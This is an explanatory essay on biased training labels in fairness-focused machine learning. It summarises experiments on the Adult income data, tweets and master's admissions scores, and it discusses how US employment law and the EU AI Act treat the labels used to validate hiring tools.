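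*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* tests five such strategies on biased labels. The first test used the Adult income data, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earn more than $50,000. Li and colleagues treated income as a biased record of something else, such as how much people deserve to earn. To simulate the true labels, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women and men had equal rates of positive labels. Each strategy began with 10 recorded labels and collected up to 200 more.

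Under a strategy designed to improve fairness, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank on the recorded labels as the number of labels increased, but it grew on the simulated true labels. The recorded labels also made men seem to be the disadvantaged group, while women were disadvantaged on the true labels.

For example, a model that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 90% of women and 67% of men on the recorded labels, so it seems to serve men worse. But if a third of women should have a high-income label, the model is right about only 67% of women. A strategy that samples more cases from the group with lower measured accuracy would still sample more men. Training on more of the biased labels would also make the model better at predicting them, which improves its measured results without making it fairer.

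The second test used 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about 10 of 170 crowd workers. For each tweet, the researchers kept the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English, a deliberate worst case. Again, the measured gap shrank while the true gap grew. In both tests, the strategy that looked fairest on the biased labels was the least fair on the better labels.

The tweets and their "true" labels came from the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had examined for dialect bias. The labels were majority votes by other crowd workers. Li and colleagues accept that these labels may be biased too, and think this would make their results understate the problem.

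Collecting data can still help. The first invented firm would learn more about its labels from 40 careful reassessments than from another thousand decisions by the same managers.

### Replacing the text with a rubric

The repairs above try to work out which labels are wrong or how much each should count. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel leave the biased labels in place and change the information the model receives about each person. They build on the finding by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that leaving out an input can improve predictions when the label is a proxy. That work didn't give a practical way to choose which inputs to leave out.

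The data were 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy in the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They created biased scores by adding a random amount with average b to each man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the average gap they added between men and women ranged from 0 to 5 points.

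To train a model on résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, a developer has to turn the text into numbers, usually with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the content. The researchers used about 1,000 numbers per applicant and left out explicit demographic details. A model could still identify an applicant's gender from these numbers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%.

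Isley and colleagues show why this matters. They rewrote each application in a male version and a female version by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Under their assumptions, the average difference between a model's predictions for the two versions is

(the difference for a model trained on the original scores) + 2b·(the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male).

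Changing the signs of gender moved that probability by 91.2 percentage points on average. The model trained on the original scores scored the female versions 0.67 points higher. With b = 2.5, the formula predicts that the male version scores about 3.9 points higher than the female (−0.67 + 5 × 0.912). The measured differences closely followed the formula. If the program had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would have taken almost no women, and the average original score of the admitted class would have fallen.

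Replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones before making the embeddings does not fully hide gender. When the researchers did this, a model could still identify gender with an AUC of 81.2%. A model trained on the redacted text gives the same answer whatever the applicant's name, but it can still penalize women through subtler differences in what they write or what others write about them.

They also tried averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removes any response to the changed details, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric described next. Averaging disadvantaged women by correcting for the original 0.67-point difference in their favour, which seems to have been a quirk of the embeddings because it disappeared when the model had more information about applicants.

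The proposed method replaces the embeddings with 396 specific measures that the researchers developed with admissions staff. Of these, 335 concern academic record (such as grades in particular courses), 39 concern recommendation letters, 14 concern the essays and 8 concern work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each measure. The researchers then trained a model to predict the same biased scores from these measures.

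Changing the signs of gender hardly affected the rubric model's predictions. At every level of added bias, it admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. The embedding model and a third model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately. As with the student dataset, a developer who had only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong model.

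Admissions officers base their scores almost entirely on things the rubric covers. Once a model has that information, the rest of the text adds little to its prediction of the original score, but it does reveal gender, which helps the model predict the added bias.

### Biased weights on legitimate criteria

A model that isn't given applicants' gender can still learn to undervalue something women do more often. Suppose public service should add 1 point to an applicant's score, and officers mark every woman down by 2 points. If 60% of applicants with public service are women, compared with 40% of those without it, a model trained on these scores without gender gives public service only 0.6 points (1 − 2 × 0.2), assuming the other criteria are unrelated to gender and public service. If the shares were 80% and 20%, the model would subtract points for public service.

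Isley and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their data, the share of women admitted stayed stable as the added bias grew, which suggests that the rubric measures carried little information about gender. Another program's criteria might carry more, and changing only names and pronouns wouldn't expose the problem.

The rubric measures can also contain other people's prejudices. Some measures record how strongly recommenders endorse an applicant. If professors write warmer letters for men, a language model can score the letters accurately and still pass on the professors' bias. Another measure, the rank of an applicant's previous institution, may reflect family income as well as ability.

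Building the rubric took extensive work with admissions staff, including reading their guidelines and observing their evaluations. This kind of work can prompt a useful discussion about which criteria a program should use. But if the staff agree on a bad criterion, the method will preserve it.

The experiment can't show whether the original scores were fair. If officers undervalued some applicants, the rubric model would look accurate for reproducing those low scores too. A model with richer information, trained on the original scores, treated the male and female versions alike, so the researchers found no sign that the officers favoured one gender. That is some evidence against gender bias, but it is little evidence about undervalued criteria or other kinds of prejudice. Later grades in the program would provide a separate check, but only for admitted applicants.

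## What do employment law and AI regulation require of the labels?

American courts have had to decide whether an employer could justify a hiring test by showing that its results agreed with supervisors' opinions. The question arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that disproportionately exclude one group, even if the employer means no harm, unless those requirements relate to job performance. Lawyers call this disproportionate effect disparate impact.

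An employer whose test has a disparate impact needs evidence that the test predicts good work. The usual evidence is a validation study, which compares people's test scores with a measure of their job performance. Employment lawyers and psychologists call that measure the criterion. The criterion is the reference label Y, and good work is the intended quantity Y*.

### Rankings that nobody could interpret

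Black employees at a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, challenged two general ability tests that the company required for skilled jobs. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what an employer must show to prove that such tests are job related. The company had hired an industrial psychologist to validate its tests only four months before the trial, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. The study compared the test scores of 105 employees, only four of whom were Black, with their supervisors' rankings of them, according to Quimbee's summary.

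The U.S. Supreme Court found the study "materially defective", partly because the rankings gave "no means of knowing what job performance criteria the supervisors were considering". One supervisor might have ranked people by speed, another by willingness to work overtime and a third by how much he liked them. The study's results were also inconsistent across jobs, and it focused on senior positions, although the company used the tests to decide who could enter lower-level jobs.

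Albemarle used its supervisors' ratings as the label, but nobody had established what those ratings measured, so the Court did not have to find that the supervisors were prejudiced. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that the tests agreed with the supervisors. The comparison between the St George's program and its panel had the same weakness.

Supervisors' judgements can also break the law directly. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that disparate impact analysis can apply to subjective or discretionary decisions as well as to formal tests. So workers can challenge the kind of decision that a developer might later use as a training label.

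### What the 1978 Guidelines say about the criterion

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Guidelines let an employer validate a test by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a trait needed for the job. The first method depends directly on labels, such as supervisors' ratings. The second can avoid them, since an employer can justify a typing test for typists without such ratings.

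Under the technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should consider possible bias "both in selection of the criterion measures and their application". This covers choosing a poor proxy, such as sales figures that depend on customers' prejudices, and scoring people unfairly on a reasonable measure. All such measures also "need to be examined for freedom from factors which would unfairly alter scores" for any group.

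Two of the Guidelines' more specific instructions apply equally well to machine learning. The first is that selection scores must not influence the judgements used as criteria. If a manager knows that the screening software gave a new employee a low score, the manager may rate that person's work lower, and the software will then seem to have predicted the rating. The second is that employers should take particular care over relevance and bias when performance measures differ significantly between groups. In the earlier example, the firm's files list 500 suited people in group A and 350 in group B. Under the Guidelines, the employer should check such files but need not presume that they are wrong.

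### Rules that count selections

The Guidelines also contain a test that needs no labels, the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a looser version of demographic parity. The model that copies the biased files selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 70%, so it fails the test.

The rule is only a rough guide. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 60%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Guidelines allow for this, and they also let agencies act on smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant.

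New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same kind of ratio for automated hiring tools. An employer must have an independent auditor carry out an impartial bias audit no more than a year before the tool is used, and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

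Like demographic parity, neither rule can distinguish the firm with biased files from the earlier one whose identical files were correct. A biased model can also pass. If 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group are suited, and a model copies files that wrongly reject 100 of B's suited applicants, it selects 500 people from A and 400 from B, a ratio of exactly 80%. That gap would be statistically clear, so an agency could still object, but an employer that checked only the ratio would not notice the bias. The ratio also misses errors that cancel out, such as files that undervalue women with career breaks and overvalue other women.

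These rules do not cover some groups, including older applicants. In the audit study of age discrimination, employers called back older applicants at about 75% of the rate for younger ones, so a model that reproduced those decisions would fall below the four-fifths threshold. But the Guidelines exclude age discrimination, which a separate federal law covers, and Local Law 144 requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity.

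### A rule about the data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) takes the other approach. It applies to the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must also formulate their assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to requiring them to state how Y relates to Y*.

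Developers must also examine the data for possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. The quoted phrase addresses the same danger as the American rule against letting test scores influence performance ratings. It would also be relevant to a welfare office that uses a model to choose whom to investigate, because that choice affects which labels the next model learns from.

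A developer working for the firm with biased files would have to write down an assumption such as "managers' past decisions measure suitability". This should prompt someone to ask how the managers decided, but Article 10 doesn't prescribe a method for finding out. Since the copying model passes equalized odds when tested against the firm's files, the developer could report having looked for bias and found none.

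| Check | Firm with biased files | Firm with correct files |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Evidence of adverse impact (70%) | Evidence of adverse impact (70%) |
| Local Law 144 | Employer publishes a ratio of 0.70 | Employer publishes a ratio of 0.70 |
| Validation against the firm's files, taken as correct | Model passes | Model passes |
| Examination of the files, with some cases reassessed | Can find the wrong labels | Should find few or none |

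Only the last check distinguishes the firms, and only if the people reassessing the cases judge them better than the managers did. The check can also do harm if the developer treats every difference between groups as bias and changes correct labels.

The American Guidelines combine the two approaches. Selection rates show which procedures need justification, and the validation study must then use a defensible criterion. A selection ratio is a useful first check because it is easy to calculate and doesn't rely on the employer's own view of its files, but interpreting it requires examining the labels.

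### Do these rules push employers towards quotas?

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion from the US Justice Department, states this objection most fully. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so almost any employer could face a claim. Defending a practice is expensive. The Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. An employer might find it cheaper to adjust its hiring until the groups' hiring rates are close enough, which means treating people differently because of their race.

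The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII by doing so, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the case as evidence that the threat of liability alone can lead an employer to discriminate.

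The Guidelines don't require equal selection rates. An employer can keep a procedure that has an adverse impact if it validates the procedure, and it doesn't need a validation study if there is no adverse impact. An employer that can't run its own study may be able to rely on one by another employer or the test's publisher. Title VII also doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and an employer that makes decisions by race can be liable for doing so, as New Haven was.

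This answers the claim that the law demands quotas, but not the claim that it encourages them. Validation is hardest for small employers. With 50 employees in a job, the correlation between test scores and performance must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. An employer could therefore have a useful test, be unable to prove its usefulness with data from its own staff, and would be tempted to adjust its selection rates instead.

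The harm done by giving in to that temptation depends on whether the labels are correct. To reach a ratio of 80%, the firm with correct files would have to either select 50 unsuited people from B or turn away 63 suited people from A. If the firm with biased files selected 50 more people from B, it could correct up to a third of its 150 wrong rejections, depending on whom it chose. So an employer that knows its files are sound has a reason to resist the pressure, and one that finds errors can correct them without a quota.

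### What applies in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, Article 10 was due to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest, partly because technical standards were not ready. Whether developers already have to comply depends on whether the postponement became law before August 2026.

The standards matter because Article 10 is general. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias in AI systems and another on the quality of datasets. Once the Commission has officially listed such a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), already describes sources of bias in AI systems and ways to assess it, but sets no requirements.

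In the United States, a 2025 executive order set out to eliminate the use of disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funding. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to her agency's change, pointing to the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases they can contain, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

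The Justice Department declared the Guidelines unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026, but acknowledged that they were still in effect. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the EEOC's plan to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent the rescission to the White House for review. On the EEOC's timetable, the Guidelines are still in effect in early December 2026, but probably won't be for long.

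On July 6 the EEOC already rescinded separate guidelines from 1979 that had encouraged employers to adopt "goals and timetables" for hiring, the federal guidance most open to the quota objection. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but still requires selection procedures to be job related. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on July 31 and should have only a limited practical effect on private employers.

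Title VII remains in force despite these changes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the National Law Review explains. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Courts may also continue to use the Guidelines' validation principles after the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines.

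The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply these steps much more leniently towards employers. Courts would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job related, and would find employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. A company could then defend a model trained on its managers' ratings without anyone examining the ratings. The office's opinion doesn't bind courts, but employers will probably cite its arguments.

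Biased labels could also defeat a plaintiff at the last step. Suppose a rejected applicant from group B proposes the flawless model from the worked example as the alternative. It looks less effective than the copying model when measured against the firm's files. Under the Justice Department's reading, a plaintiff loses if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The applicant would have to use records the firm holds to prove that the files are wrong. The EEOC also plans to propose ending the Guidelines' requirement to keep validation documents and records of selections by race, sex and ethnicity.
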